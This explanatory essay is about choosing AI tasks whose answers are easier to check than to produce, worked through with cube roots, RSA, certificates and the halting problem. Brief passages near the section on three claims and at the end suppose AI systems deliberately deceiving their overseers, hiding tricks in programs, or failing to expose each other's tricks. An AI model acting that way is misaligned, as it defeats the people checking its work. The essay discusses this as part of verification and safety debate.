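# Choosing tasks for AI whose answers are easy to check: the cube root example and its limits

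## The rule and the problem it answers

A common piece of advice for using AI systems is to give them problems that are hard to solve but whose answers are easy to check. Finding a cube root is a simple example. Finding the whole number whose cube is 571,787 takes a method or trial and error, but confirming that the answer is 83 takes only two multiplications: 83 × 83 = 6,889, and 6,889 × 83 = 571,787. Someone who never learned to extract cube roots can do this check, and it works no matter where the answer came from.

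Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text from patterns in a very large body of writing. The advice matters because their wrong answers tend to read as well as their right ones. Users can tell almost nothing about whether an answer is correct from how well it is written, so they need another way to judge it.

*Producing* an answer means finding one that nobody has supplied. *Checking* (or verifying) an answer means finding out whether a proposed one is right without relying on whoever produced it, so asking a chatbot whether it is sure is not a check. Checking independently can be hard even for a careful user. *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, points out that someone who looks up a chatbot's claim on the web may land on a search engine's summary that another language model wrote.

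The *checking cost* is the time, money and skill needed to check one answer. Checking the cube root takes a minute with a pencil. A task has a *verification asymmetry* when checking an answer takes much less effort than producing one. Some writers use a looser standard. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026), for example, counts checking as easy whenever it takes less effort than solving the problem.

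A *specification* is the written statement of what counts as a right answer. For the cube root, one line is complete: a whole number *n* with *n*³ = 571,787. Most specifications leave something out, so an answer can satisfy one without being what the person wanted. This happens even in mathematics. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, but somebody still has to compare the statement in Lean with the claim it is meant to express. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the example of an announced argument about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A paper of October 2026 reported discrepancies between that argument and the version that Lean accepted.

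### Smith's dilemma and Carpenter's reply

Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, argues that you can't trust a language model to answer a question unless you already know the answer, in which case you don't need to ask. For his article *Large Language Models Are Often Wrong, Never in Doubt* (2024), in the online magazine Mind Matters, he put some financial questions to ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini and Copilot. The answers from all three favored borrowing for one year at 9% over borrowing for ten years at 1%. ChatGPT calculated a return of 11,878% on a life insurance policy. Gemini calculated an effective monthly rent of $2,422 for a retirement community that charges $3,500 a month plus a nonrefundable $316,000.

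Smith's own examples count against the second half's assumption that a person who lacks the answer also has no way to judge one. He remarks that his readers knew at once that 11,878% was not credible, though presumably few of them could have worked out the true figure. They also knew that an upfront fee cannot lower the rent. But such crude checks catch only wildly wrong answers. If ChatGPT had put the return at 6%, most readers would have had no grounds to object. The loan question is worse, because a reader who simply added up the interest would get $9 on every $100 for the short loan and about $10 for the long one, and would accept the wrong answer.

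Smith repeated the dilemma in August 2025, at the end of Mind Matters' *ChatGPT-5 Tries Out “Rotated” Tic-Tac-Toe. You Be the Judge…* (2025). He had asked GPT-5 about a version of tic-tac-toe in which the players turn the board by 90 degrees before they start, which changes nothing because the turned grid is the same. GPT-5's output correctly described the game as mathematically identical, then, on request, ranked three rotations by how badly each would confuse people. The statistician Andrew Gelman linked to the story on his blog. Bob Carpenter, a computational statistician, replied to Smith in the comments under *Chatbot still can’t handle tic tac toe* (2025). Carpenter wrote that Smith's line was wrong because it overlooked the asymmetry between generating a correct answer and verifying one.

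Carpenter's evidence came from his own work. He draws charts with pandas and plotnine, two Python libraries for handling and plotting data. He knows them, in a sense, but can never remember the exact commands that put the x axis on a logarithmic scale and remove the ticks and labels from the y axis. Now he describes the chart to a chatbot, gets the code, and checks that it is correct. Before, he had to search through documentation, tutorials and forum answers, so he put fewer figures in his writing.

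Carpenter also connected the point to the theory of computation. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. You can think of solving such a problem as guessing a solution and then checking it. If the language model guesses much better than its user does, the user skips most of the search. The drawback he names is the amount of computing the guessing takes.

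Anyone can see from a chart whether the axis is logarithmic, but not whether the code silently dropped some rows of the data or averaged the wrong column. Catching those errors takes someone who can read the code or who knows roughly what the numbers should be. Carpenter's reply works for him because he already has a rough idea of the answer.

Gelman had made much the same point earlier that year in *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* (2025). He called Smith's dilemma "literally true" but noted that it leaves out experts who don't know the answer and can still test a possible one by running code or looking something up. After Carpenter's comment, he wrote in *Generate but verify* that chatbots are good at generating and bad at verifying. On this reading, Smith and Carpenter barely disagree. Smith is worried about people who treat a chatbot's output as if somebody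 had already checked it. Gelman guesses that many of the notorious failures, such as a US health department report with fake references, happened because people did this.

The "bad at verifying" half of the formula has held up less well. One reader of Gelman's post already found language models excellent at comparing two documents, and said they caught problems that several rounds of human review had missed. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) suggests that models may be relatively better referees than authors. *Use of AI in mathematical research* (Etingof, 2026), a guide for young mathematicians, recommends passing an AI-written proof to a second model before spending any time on it, but warns that agreement between two or three models is weak evidence, since they can share training data and styles of error. A second model can therefore reject bad answers with little effort, but it is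 a poor final check on the answers it accepts.

Another reader, objecting from the opposite side, finds it more work to verify reasonable-sounding text than to write it, and harder to find a subtle bug than to write the code. A third, who writes complex database queries, reported that Claude's versions are fast and beautifully structured but usually wrong, and that the errors are quick to spot. A fourth thought AI wasted his time in a language he knew by heart but saved him a lot of time in one where he was rusty. All of them were talking about code, so it seems that code is not always easy to check. How hard it is to check compared with writing it depends on the particular job and on who is checking.

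Smith's examples go out of date quickly as models improve, but the dilemma lasts longer. Gelman observes in *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026) that developers often get a system to do in one year what they wrongly claimed for it the year before, and a reader there reported that a newer model saw through a chess puzzle that had fooled OpenAI's o1. A lower error rate makes an unchecked answer more likely to be right, but the user still doesn't know which answers are wrong. *Automation and Validation* (2025) says an AI that gets 90% of its work right could be very valuable, provided one can pick out the other 10%.

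The underlying question is older than this exchange. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Mike Loukides asked in *Getting the Right Answer from ChatGPT* (2023) how much he would need to know to tell whether its answer was correct. He multiplied two eight-digit primes, 99,999,787 and 99,999,821, and asked ChatGPT whether the product, 9,999,960,800,038,127, was prime. ChatGPT correctly said it was not, but gave a false reason, that the number was divisible by 29. When he asked it to reconsider, it apologised and offered three new factors, all wrong.

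Loukides concluded that anyone who needs to know that an answer is correct must be able to solve the problem, or to do the research needed to solve it. His own test suggests a weaker requirement. Dividing his number by 29 leaves a remainder of 10, so ChatGPT's first reason for calling it "not prime" was wrong. The three factors ChatGPT gave later end in 3, 1 and 1, so their product ends in 3, but his number ends in 7. If ChatGPT had given the two true factors, someone who didn't know how to factor could have confirmed them with one multiplication. The verdict "not prime" was correct, but he could not have checked it so easily on its own.

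### The rule as working advice

The fullest record of someone sorting his own tasks this way is *Large Language Models in Math*, by Aaron Pixton (2025), a mathematician at the University of Michigan. Written in August 2025, it reports what he had learned from three years of experiments. He found language models helpful for writing code to test or visualise examples, finding possibly relevant papers, and working with LaTeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians use. He found them unhelpful for coming up with proofs, reading papers, and teaching him mathematics directly. He concluded that the models are a lot more useful when the user can easily verify the quality of the output.

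The details bear him out, mostly. When Pixton asks for a program, he tests it on small cases that he has already worked out by hand. When he asks for a diagram, he compiles it and looks. Literature search is the odd one on the helpful list, because checking a suggestion means reading the paper, and he warns against trusting the model's summary in place of that. It pays anyway. He once had a hunch that a certain vector space should exist for every connected graph, a thing that is hard to put into keywords, and among the few papers that the model suggested was exactly what he wanted. He could recognise it when he saw it. (A search that misses the best paper looks just like one that doesn't, so he is checking what turned up and not what is missing.)

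Proofs take more work to check. Pixton says that a human proof usually has a few places where an error is likely, and a reader can see where they are, but that in a language model's proof every line is suspect. In his example, an argument split into two cases, *n* odd and *n* even, and the even case included the words "Since *n*/2 is odd", which is false whenever *n* is divisible by 4. A reader can miss an error like that, and Pixton suspects that most people are worse at checking such proofs than they think. He has seen mathematicians post AI proofs that impressed them but turned out to be bogus.

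Etingof also complained that the models' proofs used only standard techniques, without ideas fitted to the problem. Easier checking would not have fixed that. His list reflects both what the models of 2025 could do and what he could verify, and the models have since improved. By May 2026 he was telling students that they could use strong models, with care, to prove and disprove statements. He still demanded checking. Students must understand in full detail whatever they use, and should write the proof themselves at the end. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, likewise reports that he speeds up routine work with AI and checks the output independently.

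Others give similar advice, and some add to it. *Trusting AI* (2025), a post on Seth Godin's blog, says it is useful to trust an AI with tasks where the user can inspect the work first and with tasks where a mistake is easy to undo. The second kind doesn't need a check. Cunningham proposes asking for both the answer and a way to verify it, as programmers already do when they ask for a program and a set of tests. The mathematician Terence Tao says in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* that the amount of AI one can profitably use is roughly proportional to how strict one's verification is.

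### Three claims that are easy to confuse

So far this has been advice to users to give AI tasks whose answers they can check. People also use the same examples to support two other claims, and it helps to treat them separately.

One is a prediction by the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, that AI will master the checkable tasks first. His reason is that developers can improve a model by having it attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that pass a check. The other is a safety policy that people should rely on powerful AI only where they can check its work. It is meant for systems whose mistakes or deliberate deceptions could do serious damage, so much more is at stake than time saved on charts.

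The advice doesn't depend on the prediction, because Carpenter would save the same hours if the models had become good at plotting code by some other route. The prediction could also be right and the advice still wrong. The answer keys and tests that developers use in training may not help a user with a new problem, and a model might become so reliable on some tasks that checking every answer would waste more than it saved. The safety policy can be right even where the advice is too strict. Someone choosing a film loses little by skipping the check, but someone relying on an AI's work to keep a more powerful AI under control might not get a second try. The first two claims also don't show that the policy is workable. That depends on whether the work that matters most for safety is easy to check, which is disputed.

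## Cube roots worked through

The number 571,787 is an easy example because its cube root is a whole number. Some other cube roots never come out exactly, some have several right answers, and one kind is so hard to find that internet encryption relies on the difficulty.

### Guessing and multiplying out

You can find the cube root of a six-digit perfect cube in a few seconds if you remember the cubes of the digits from 0 to 9, which are 0, 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216, 343, 512 and 729. The web tutorial *Mental Math* uses 571,787 as its example. The last digit is 7, and the only cube in the list that ends in 7 is 27 (3³), so the root ends in 3. The thousands are 571, which lies between 512 (8³) and 729 (9³), so the root lies between 80 and 90 and must be 83.

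The last-digit step works because the cubes of the digits 0 to 9 all end in different digits. It fails for square roots because some squares share a last digit (4² and 6² both end in 6).

The trick also requires the number to be a perfect cube. It ignores the hundreds and tens digits, so for 571,777 it again gives 83, although 83³ is 571,787. It gives 83 for all 21,700 numbers ending in 7 from 512,007 to 728,997, and 83 is the cube root of only one of them. The error can also be large. For 1,332, the tutorial's own warning example, the trick gives 18, whose cube is 5,832, while the true root is about 11.003.

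Multiplying out catches all these errors because it compares every digit, including those the trick doesn't use. A weaker check might miss them. Someone who confirmed only that 3³ ends in 7 and that 571 lies between 512 and 729 would be repeating the trick, and would accept 83 in all 21,700 cases.

An old bookkeeping check called casting out nines takes less work than the two multiplications needed to cube a number, but it misses about one wrong number in nine. It relies on the fact that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder after division by 9. The digits of 83 add up to 11, which leaves 2, and 2³ = 8, so the cube of 83 must leave 8. The digits of 571,787 add up to 35, which also leaves 8, so 83 passes. The digits of 571,777 add up to 34, which leaves 7, so 83 can't be its cube root. But if two digits of 571,787 are swapped to give 571,877, the sum is still 35, and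 the check accepts 83 even though it is wrong, which is called a *false pass*.

With a check that has no false passes, you can use a quite unreliable source of guesses. If a source is right one time in five, and each guess is a fresh attempt, you need five guesses on average, which costs ten multiplications. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* makes the same point about generative AI. The guesses do have to vary, though. The trick will produce 83 for 571,777 as often as anyone tries it, and the check will reject it each time without bringing the right answer any closer. (Here there is no whole-number answer to find. The cube of 82 is 551,368, which is too small, and the cube of 83 is already too big.)

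Longer roots are easier to guess wrong but hardly any harder to check. The tutorial extends the trick to three-digit roots with a step that uses remainders after division by 11. For 101,847,563, the first digit is 4, the last is 7, and the remainder step gives 5. The middle digit is then 4 + 7 − 5 = 6, so the root is 467. Subtracting the wrong way round gives −6, which leaves remainder 5 after division by 11, so the answer becomes 457. That looks as plausible as 467, but 457³ is 95,443,993, more than six million short, and checking this still takes two multiplications.

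The check works equally well on a person's guesses. A reader of Gelman's post *Generate but verify* had a language model write tests, which revealed bugs in code the reader had written himself and had been using for months.

### Approximate answers

The cube root of 2 is irrational, so no finite decimal equals it exactly. A check that required the cube to be exactly 2 would reject every decimal answer, including a calculator's 1.25992105, whose cube is too big by about 0.0000000005. The check therefore needs a *tolerance*, which is how far off an answer may be.

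Suppose somebody proposes 1.26. Its square is 1.5876 and its cube is 2.000376, so the cube is too big by 0.000376. To find out how far off 1.26 itself is, call the proposed answer *c* and the true root *r*, and use the identity

*c*³ − *r*³ = (*c* − *r*)(*c*² + *cr* + *r*²).

The left side is 0.000376. On the right, *c* − *r* is the error we want. Since *r* is very close to *c*, each of the three terms in the second bracket is close to *c*², and their sum is close to 3*c*². So

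*c* − *r* ≈ 0.000376 / (3 × 1.26²) = 0.000376 / 4.7628 ≈ 0.000079.

The true root is therefore about 1.259921. Nobody had to know it beforehand to measure the error in 1.26.

You can also find two numbers that the root lies between, which takes no algebra. The cube of 1.2599 is about 1.99990, below 2, and the cube of 1.2600 is 2.000376, above 2. Larger numbers have larger cubes, so the root is guaranteed to lie between 1.2599 and 1.2600, whereas the formula gave only a close estimate.

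Whether 1.26 is a correct answer for the cube root of 2 depends on the precision requested. The root rounds to 1.26 at two decimal places and 1.260 at three, but to 1.2599 at four, so 1.2600 would be wrong. To confirm the four-place answer, one can cube the numbers half a unit to either side in the last place. The cube of 1.25985 is about 1.99966 and the cube of 1.25995 is about 2.00014, so the root lies between 1.25985 and 1.25995 and rounds to 1.2599.

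A tolerance can also apply to the wrong quantity. If a program accepts any answer whose cube is within 0.001 of the target, it works well for the cube root of 2, where it keeps the error in the root to about 0.0002. But the cube root of 0.000001 is 0.01, and the program would also accept 0.02, which is twice as big, because its cube is 0.000008 and misses the target by only 0.000007. With large numbers, the program can reject good answers. The cube of 83 misses 571,777 by 10, but dividing that by 3 × 83² shows that 83 is only about 0.0005 too big, which makes it an excellent approximation even though it is wrong as a whole-number root.

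In *Feynman vs. The Abacus*, an excerpt from his memoir, the physicist Richard Feynman tells a story about this kind of estimate. An abacus salesman in a Brazilian restaurant challenged him to an arithmetic contest. The salesman won easily at addition and narrowly at multiplication, and they tied at long division. The salesman then proposed cube roots and wrote down 1729.03.

Feynman happened to know that a cubic foot contains 1,728 cubic inches, so 12³ = 1,728 and the cube root of 1,729.03 had to be slightly more than 12. A small fractional increase in a number raises its cube root by about one third of that fraction. Since 1,729.03 exceeds 1,728 by 1.03, the root exceeds 12 by about 12 × 1.03 / (3 × 1,728), or 0.002384. Oliver Knill (2020) compares this estimate, 12.002384, with the true value, 12.0023837857, in *Feynman*, a note on a film version of the scene.

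By Feynman's account, the salesman first announced 12. When Feynman called for more digits, the salesman worked out 12.01. By then Feynman had 12.002 and two further digits, and the waiters declared him the winner because he had more digits. Nobody in the story checked the answers by cubing them. That would have shown that the salesman's second answer, despite its two extra digits, was worse than his first. The cube of 12.01 is about 1,732.32, which is 3.29 too big, whereas the cube of 12 is only 1.03 too small.

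### Several right answers

If you ask for the cube root of −8, you probably expect −2, since (−2) × (−2) × (−2) = −8. The complex numbers, which include a number *i* whose square is −1, contain two more. One is 1 + *i*√3. Its square is 1 + 2*i*√3 − 3, or −2 + 2*i*√3. Multiplying by 1 + *i*√3 again gives −2 − 2*i*√3 + 2*i*√3 − 6, and the terms with *i* cancel to leave −8. The other is 1 − *i*√3, which can be checked the same way.

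Software may return either a real or a complex cube root. In Python, raising −8 to the power 1/3 gives a complex number very close to 1 + 1.732*i*, while the library function for cube roots gives −2. Both answers follow accepted conventions. Mathematicians who work with complex numbers usually take the cube root with the largest real part, and 1 is larger than −2. But someone drawing the curve of cube roots on ordinary axes needs the real one.

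Cubing the answer won't reveal the problem, because both answers meet the specification, "a number whose cube is −8". The person wanted a *real* number whose cube is −8. Adding that word fixes the request and takes almost no effort to check, but only someone who knows that the complex roots exist would think to add it. In real work, it is harder to make the specification match what the person wants, as a later section describes.

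Sometimes a problem doesn't contain the information needed to pick out the right answer. Arithmetic *modulo* 533 keeps only the remainder after division by 533. *Coding Side-Information for Implementing Cubic Transformation* (2015) describes an encryption scheme and gives an example in which the sender's message is the number 8. She cubes it and gets 512. The receiver, who knows the secret factors of 533, can work out cube roots modulo 533, but he finds three of them, 8, 254 and 336. The cube of 254, for example, is 16,387,064, which is 30,744 × 533 + 512. All three pass the check, and the receiver can't work out which one the sender meant by doing more arithmetic. She therefore also has to send information about her message's position when the roots are listed in order of size.

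### Hard for a person, easy for a machine

The error estimate for 1.26 also gives a way to produce cube roots. If a guess *x* for the cube root of *a* has a cube that is too big by *x*³ − *a*, then *x* itself is too big by about (*x*³ − *a*) / 3*x*². Subtracting that amount gives a better guess:

new *x* = *x* − (*x*³ − *a*) / 3*x*² = (2*x* + *a*/*x*²) / 3.

This is Newton's method for cube roots. Here are two steps for 571,787, starting from 80:

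- 571,787 / 80² ≈ 89.3417, and (160 + 89.3417) / 3 ≈ 83.1139.
- 571,787 / 83.1139² ≈ 82.7727, and (166.2278 + 82.7727) / 3 ≈ 83.0002.

The error falls from 3 to 0.11 to 0.0002. Once a guess is close, each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits. (Feynman's calculation in the restaurant amounts to one step of Newton's method from 12.)

The doubling makes the method fast on a computer even when the numbers are very long. A program can do the early steps with short numbers and needs full length only for the last one, so all the earlier steps together take no longer than the last. *The complexity of multiple-precision arithmetic* (2010) uses this argument to show that, for long numbers, finding a reciprocal takes at most about as long as three multiplications, and a division takes at most as long as four.

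By the same rough count, the last step in finding a cube root needs one squaring and one division, which together take about as much work as five multiplications. The earlier steps add at most another five, and checking the answer takes two multiplications. So a computer does at most about five times as much work to find a cube root as to check one, however many digits the number has. Programs can also handle inputs on which the mental trick fails, since the textbook *Modern Computer Arithmetic* (2010) points to standard algorithms for whole-number roots and for detecting exact powers.

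The gap between finding a cube root and checking it is much wider for a person with a pencil and no method. Feynman remarks that each new digit of a cube root takes more work to extract by arithmetic than the one before. His contest also shows how much a task's difficulty depends on who is doing it. The salesman was faster at adding, but he had learned to move beads rather than to estimate, and Feynman never managed to explain the approximation to him.

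The cube root is therefore a rather odd example of a good use for AI. *LLM’s Verification Problem* includes simple calculations among the tasks that are easy to verify, because a calculator can check them. But anyone with a calculator can use it to find the cube root, faster and more reliably than by asking a chatbot. Only someone without the right tool would find a cube root much easier to check than to produce.

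### Cube roots modulo a large number

A small change to the question makes it extremely hard for machines too. Ask for a whole number whose cube leaves the remainder 17 after division by 55. The answer is 8, because 8³ = 512 = 9 × 55 + 17. With a modulus as small as 55, you can find it by trying every number in turn. With a modulus hundreds of digits long, trying every number is hopeless, and Newton's method doesn't help, as these values suggest:

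| Number | Its cube | Remainder after division by 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 216 | 51 |
| 7 | 343 | 13 |
| 8 | 512 | 17 |
| 9 | 729 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 |

The ordinary cubes rise steadily, so you can tell from a wrong guess whether to go up or down and by how much. The remainders rise and fall irregularly. If you try 9 and get 14 when you wanted 17, you know that 9 is wrong, but not whether the right number is nearby. The check is just as reliable, but it no longer helps you improve a guess.

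The encryption system RSA relies on this difficulty. The key's owner picks two large primes, *p* and *q*, keeps them secret and publishes their product, *N*. In the version with exponent 3, a sender cubes the message and transmits the remainder after division by *N*. The receiver reads it by taking a cube root modulo *N*. *SAT and Lattice Reduction for Integer Factorization* (2024) notes that this version requires that 3 divide neither *p* − 1 nor *q* − 1. Every remainder then has exactly one cube root. The toy modulus 55 = 5 × 11 meets this requirement, since 3 divides neither 4 nor 10. The modulus 533 = 13 × 41 doesn't, because 3 divides 12, which is why the receiver found three roots there.

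Someone who knows the two primes can take the root easily. The same paper gives an equation for the decryption exponent *d*, the power that undoes the cubing:

3*d* + 2(*p* + *q*) = 2*N* + 3.

For the toy case this is 3*d* + 32 = 113, so *d* = 27. Raising 17 to the 27th power and taking the remainder after division by 55 gives 8. A computer can do this quickly even with enormous numbers, by squaring repeatedly and taking the remainder at each step. An outsider knows *N* but not *p* + *q*, and so can't work out *d*. Finding the cube root is therefore easy for someone who knows *p* + *q* but, as far as anyone has shown, practically impossible for an outsider.

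A full-size modulus in RSA-2048, the common version, has about 617 digits, according to Business Standard's *Explained*, and conventional computers have no known practical way to factor it. Checking a proposed cube root still takes two multiplications, with a remainder taken after each, which a computer finishes in a tiny fraction of a second.

Some instances are still easy. If the message is so small that its cube is less than *N*, the remainder is the cube itself, and an ordinary cube root recovers the message. Someone who receives 27 modulo 55 can guess that the message was 3. *Cryptographic applications of capacity theory* (2016) also describes "stereotyped" messages, where an eavesdropper who already knows most of the text can calculate the rest. Practical systems guard against this by padding the message in a prescribed way before encrypting it.

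Nobody has proved that the general problem is hard, or that taking roots is as hard as factoring. *When e-th Roots Become Easier Than Factoring* (Joux, Naccache and Thomé, 2007) shows that taking roots can be easier than factoring with known methods if the attacker can first obtain the roots of many other chosen numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports a newer attack of this type, from the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria, that cuts the work for a 2,048-bit key from about 2¹¹² operations to 2⁹⁰. But it applies only to RSA without padding, and the attacker must first send billions of queries to a device that holds the secret key.

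Finding the factors of a large number can take far more computation than checking them. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI* (2026) reports that Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the factors of RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in September 2026. Claude had helped adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. The computation ran for 10 days on up to 2,048 processors and used about 30 processor-years. Anyone can check the result with one multiplication. Weis said the experiment did not significantly speed up the factoring algorithm itself or endanger 2,048-bit keys.

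In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, and Elon Musk said he had heard it from several people. On November 30 Anthropic published a paper on a theoretical attack, but NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that the attack affected only lattice-based encryption, a different family of methods from RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) also found nothing about RSA in the paper.

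Outsiders had no way to check the rumour, but a company that could factor such numbers could prove it without revealing its method. It would only have to publish the two factors of a 617-digit modulus that somebody else had chosen, and anyone with a computer could multiply them to check the answer. But if a company publishes no factors, that doesn't show that it can't find them.

There is no point in giving a chatbot a cube root modulo a 617-digit number, because no publicly known system can solve it, even though it fits the advice about hard problems with easy checks better than almost anything else. There is also little point in giving it an ordinary cube root, because a calculator is better. Carpenter's plotting code was a better task, because the chatbot could write it and he had no quicker tool.

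## Which tasks are easier to check than to do

Carpenter could check a chart by looking at it, but many tasks take as much work to check as to do, or more. In his July 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei gave examples of all three kinds and predicted that AI will master the checkable tasks first.

### Three groups of tasks

A sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. The solver tries numbers and takes many of them back, while a checker only has to confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. Wei says the same of the questions in BrowseComp, a test for AI systems that search the web. Finding an answer may mean going through hundreds of websites, but anyone with a candidate answer can look up directly whether it fits the question.

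Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Addition involves no failed attempts that a checker could skip, so the checker goes through the same 900 columns. Casting out nines saves no work here, because it requires adding up the digits of both numbers and their sum, about 2,700 digits. It does save work when checking the product of the two numbers. Long multiplication takes 810,000 products of single digits, while the check requires adding up only about 3,600 digits, though it can miss an error.

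*LLM's Verification Problem* adds two cases where checking takes about as much work as doing the task. The first is translation, on the grounds that the checker would have to translate the passage too. That seems too strong for someone who reads both languages well and can compare the texts sentence by sentence, but it holds for anyone who needs a dictionary to read the original. The second is extracting one figure from a particular table in each of a million PDF files. A language model can do this, but to check a figure, a person has to open the file, find the table and read the number, which is the same work as extracting it by hand.

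Wei's examples of the third group are an essay, which may take longer to fact-check than to write, and a diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether that is good for people in general.

Wei compares the work of checking an answer with the work of *proposing* one, and proposing is only part of producing a right answer. The person who made up the diet skipped the trial, but a nutritionist who had to deliver a diet that improves health would need to run it. Similarly, a writer who looked up every fact before using it would spend about as long on the facts as the fact-checker does. So the third group mostly contains tasks where a person, or a language model within seconds, can give an answer without doing the work that would make it reliable.

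You can tell whether a task is easier to check than to do by imagining that you already have the answer and listing what you would still have to do to check it. If most of the producer's work is trial and error, you can skip that work. If the answer depends on every step, as in a long sum, you will probably have to repeat the steps. If the answer makes a claim about something outside itself, such as people's health in ten years, you have to find out whether the claim is true, even if the producer never did.

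### P, NP and certificates

Computer scientists have a precise version of the first group. One example is finding out whether a map of towns and roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once, which mathematicians call a *Hamiltonian cycle*. If every pair of 20 towns had a road between them, there would be about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips, and on a real map most of them use roads that don't exist. Some methods are better than trying them all, but no known method is fast on every large map. Checking a proposed order for the 20 towns, however, only means looking for 20 roads.

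The answer is "yes, a round trip exists". The order of the towns is a *certificate*, which is extra information given with an answer to make it quick to check. Without the certificate, you would have to search for a round trip yourself.

The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The class NP, which Carpenter brought up, contains the questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. More exactly, a question is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking program *V* such that, for every input *x*,

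the answer is yes ⟺ there is a certificate *w* for which *V*(*x*, *w*) accepts,

where the length of *w* is at most polynomial in the length of *x*. The double arrow matters in both directions. Every true "yes" has a certificate that passes, and no certificate passes when the answer is no.

Every question in P is also in NP, because the checking program can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some questions have quick checks but no quick way to answer them. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about the field, judged in June 2026 that there was not even a viable approach. A proof would have to rule out every fast algorithm, including those that nobody has thought of. Finding one fast algorithm for the round-trip question would be enough to disprove the conjecture.

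Even if the conjecture is true, it implies less about everyday tasks than people sometimes think. NP is defined by having quick checks, so the conjecture implies that some tasks with quick checks are hard to do, but not how many tasks have quick checks. These checks are also guaranteed only for "yes" answers. If a map has no round trip, there is in general no known short certificate to prove it.

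A certificate can make a very hard check easy. Suppose you want a number that is the product of exactly two primes. A computer can make one quickly by finding two large primes and multiplying them, even if they have 1,000 digits each, as in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. But if you are given only the 2,000-digit product, a fast test will show that it isn't prime, and no known fast method will show whether it has two prime factors or three. Even with small numbers, you can't tell by looking that 8,633 is 89 × 97 while 7,429 is 17 × 19 × 23. If the two factors are supplied as a certificate, you can check the number by multiplying them and testing that each is prime.

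Whoever made the number already had the factors and could have sent them at no cost. The same is often true of ordinary work:

| Answer | Checking it alone | What to ask for as well | Checking it then |
|---|---|---|---|
| This number is a product of two primes | Factor it | The two primes | Multiply, and test each one |
| This map has a round trip | Search for one | The order of the towns | Look for each road |
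| A figure from a long PDF | Find the table | The page, row and column | Turn to the page |
| A factual claim in an essay | Research it | The source and the passage | Read the passage |

The last two checks are weaker than the mathematical ones. A page number lets you find the figure, but there may be a corrected table twenty pages later, and a source can itself be wrong.

The person who sets the task can also make checking easier by preparing material in advance. Wei calls this front-loading, and his examples are an answer key for a competition problem and a set of test cases for a program. It helps more with some tasks than others. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones is enough to confirm many answers, but a name that isn't on the list still has to be looked up.

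Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much an answer key helps a language model check answers. They had models mark one system's answers to hard competition mathematics problems, then compared the marks with those of an exact rule-based program. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the large model DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without the answer key and 0.98 with it. A model about 400 times smaller scored 0.97 with the key, so having the key mattered far more than the size of the checker.

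But an answer key can be a poor way to check a task that has many right answers. Chandak and colleagues give the example of drawing a network that contains a loop. Tracing the loop is simpler than working out whether the network matches the one in the key.

### Programs that stop

Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, reject the idea that checking is generally easier than producing. Their strongest example is writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" is enough. But no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

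Alan Turing proved a result of this kind in 1936. Suppose a program *H* could always determine correctly whether a program halts on a given input. Then somebody could write a program *D* that takes the text of a program, uses *H* to find out whether that program halts when it runs on its own text, and does the opposite. When *D* runs on its own text, it runs forever if *H* gives "yes" and stops if *H* gives "no". *H* is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

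The usual reply is that nobody needs to check every program. If you asked for a program that halts and received one you couldn't follow, you could ask for a clearer one. You might accept only programs without loops, or with loops that run a fixed number of times. You would then reject many programs that do halt. These *false rejections* (right answers that fail the check) do little harm when another right answer is easy to get.

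You can also ask for a proof that a program stops. Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides both *a* and *b* keeps replacing the pair (*a*, *b*) with *b* and the remainder of *a* divided by *b*, until the remainder is 0. You can't tell in advance how many steps this will take, but the remainder gets smaller every time and can't fall below 0, so the program must stop. Whoever wrote the program could include this proof with it.

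Probably the best objection to the example is that it compares two rather different tasks. The producer has to write only one program that halts, while the checker needs a method that works for all programs. In a fairer comparison, the producer would have to list, for any given length, every program of that length that halts, and no procedure can do that either.

These replies work best when whoever gives the answer wants it to be clear. Sending back answers that look doubtful doesn't help against a program that was written to run forever but looks as if it stops. If somebody else points out the trick, you can confirm it easily. If nobody does, there may still be a trick that nobody has found. Whether AI systems could be relied on to point out each other's tricks is part of the dispute about alignment research, which a later section covers.

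How much easier a task is to check than to do depends on the task and the form of the answer, and a claim about all cases is usually harder to check than a single example. For example, a famous rule in mathematics takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until the result is 1. Checking that the process reaches 1 from 27 takes 111 steps. No one has proved that it reaches 1 from every starting number, and a list of millions of successful runs wouldn't prove it.

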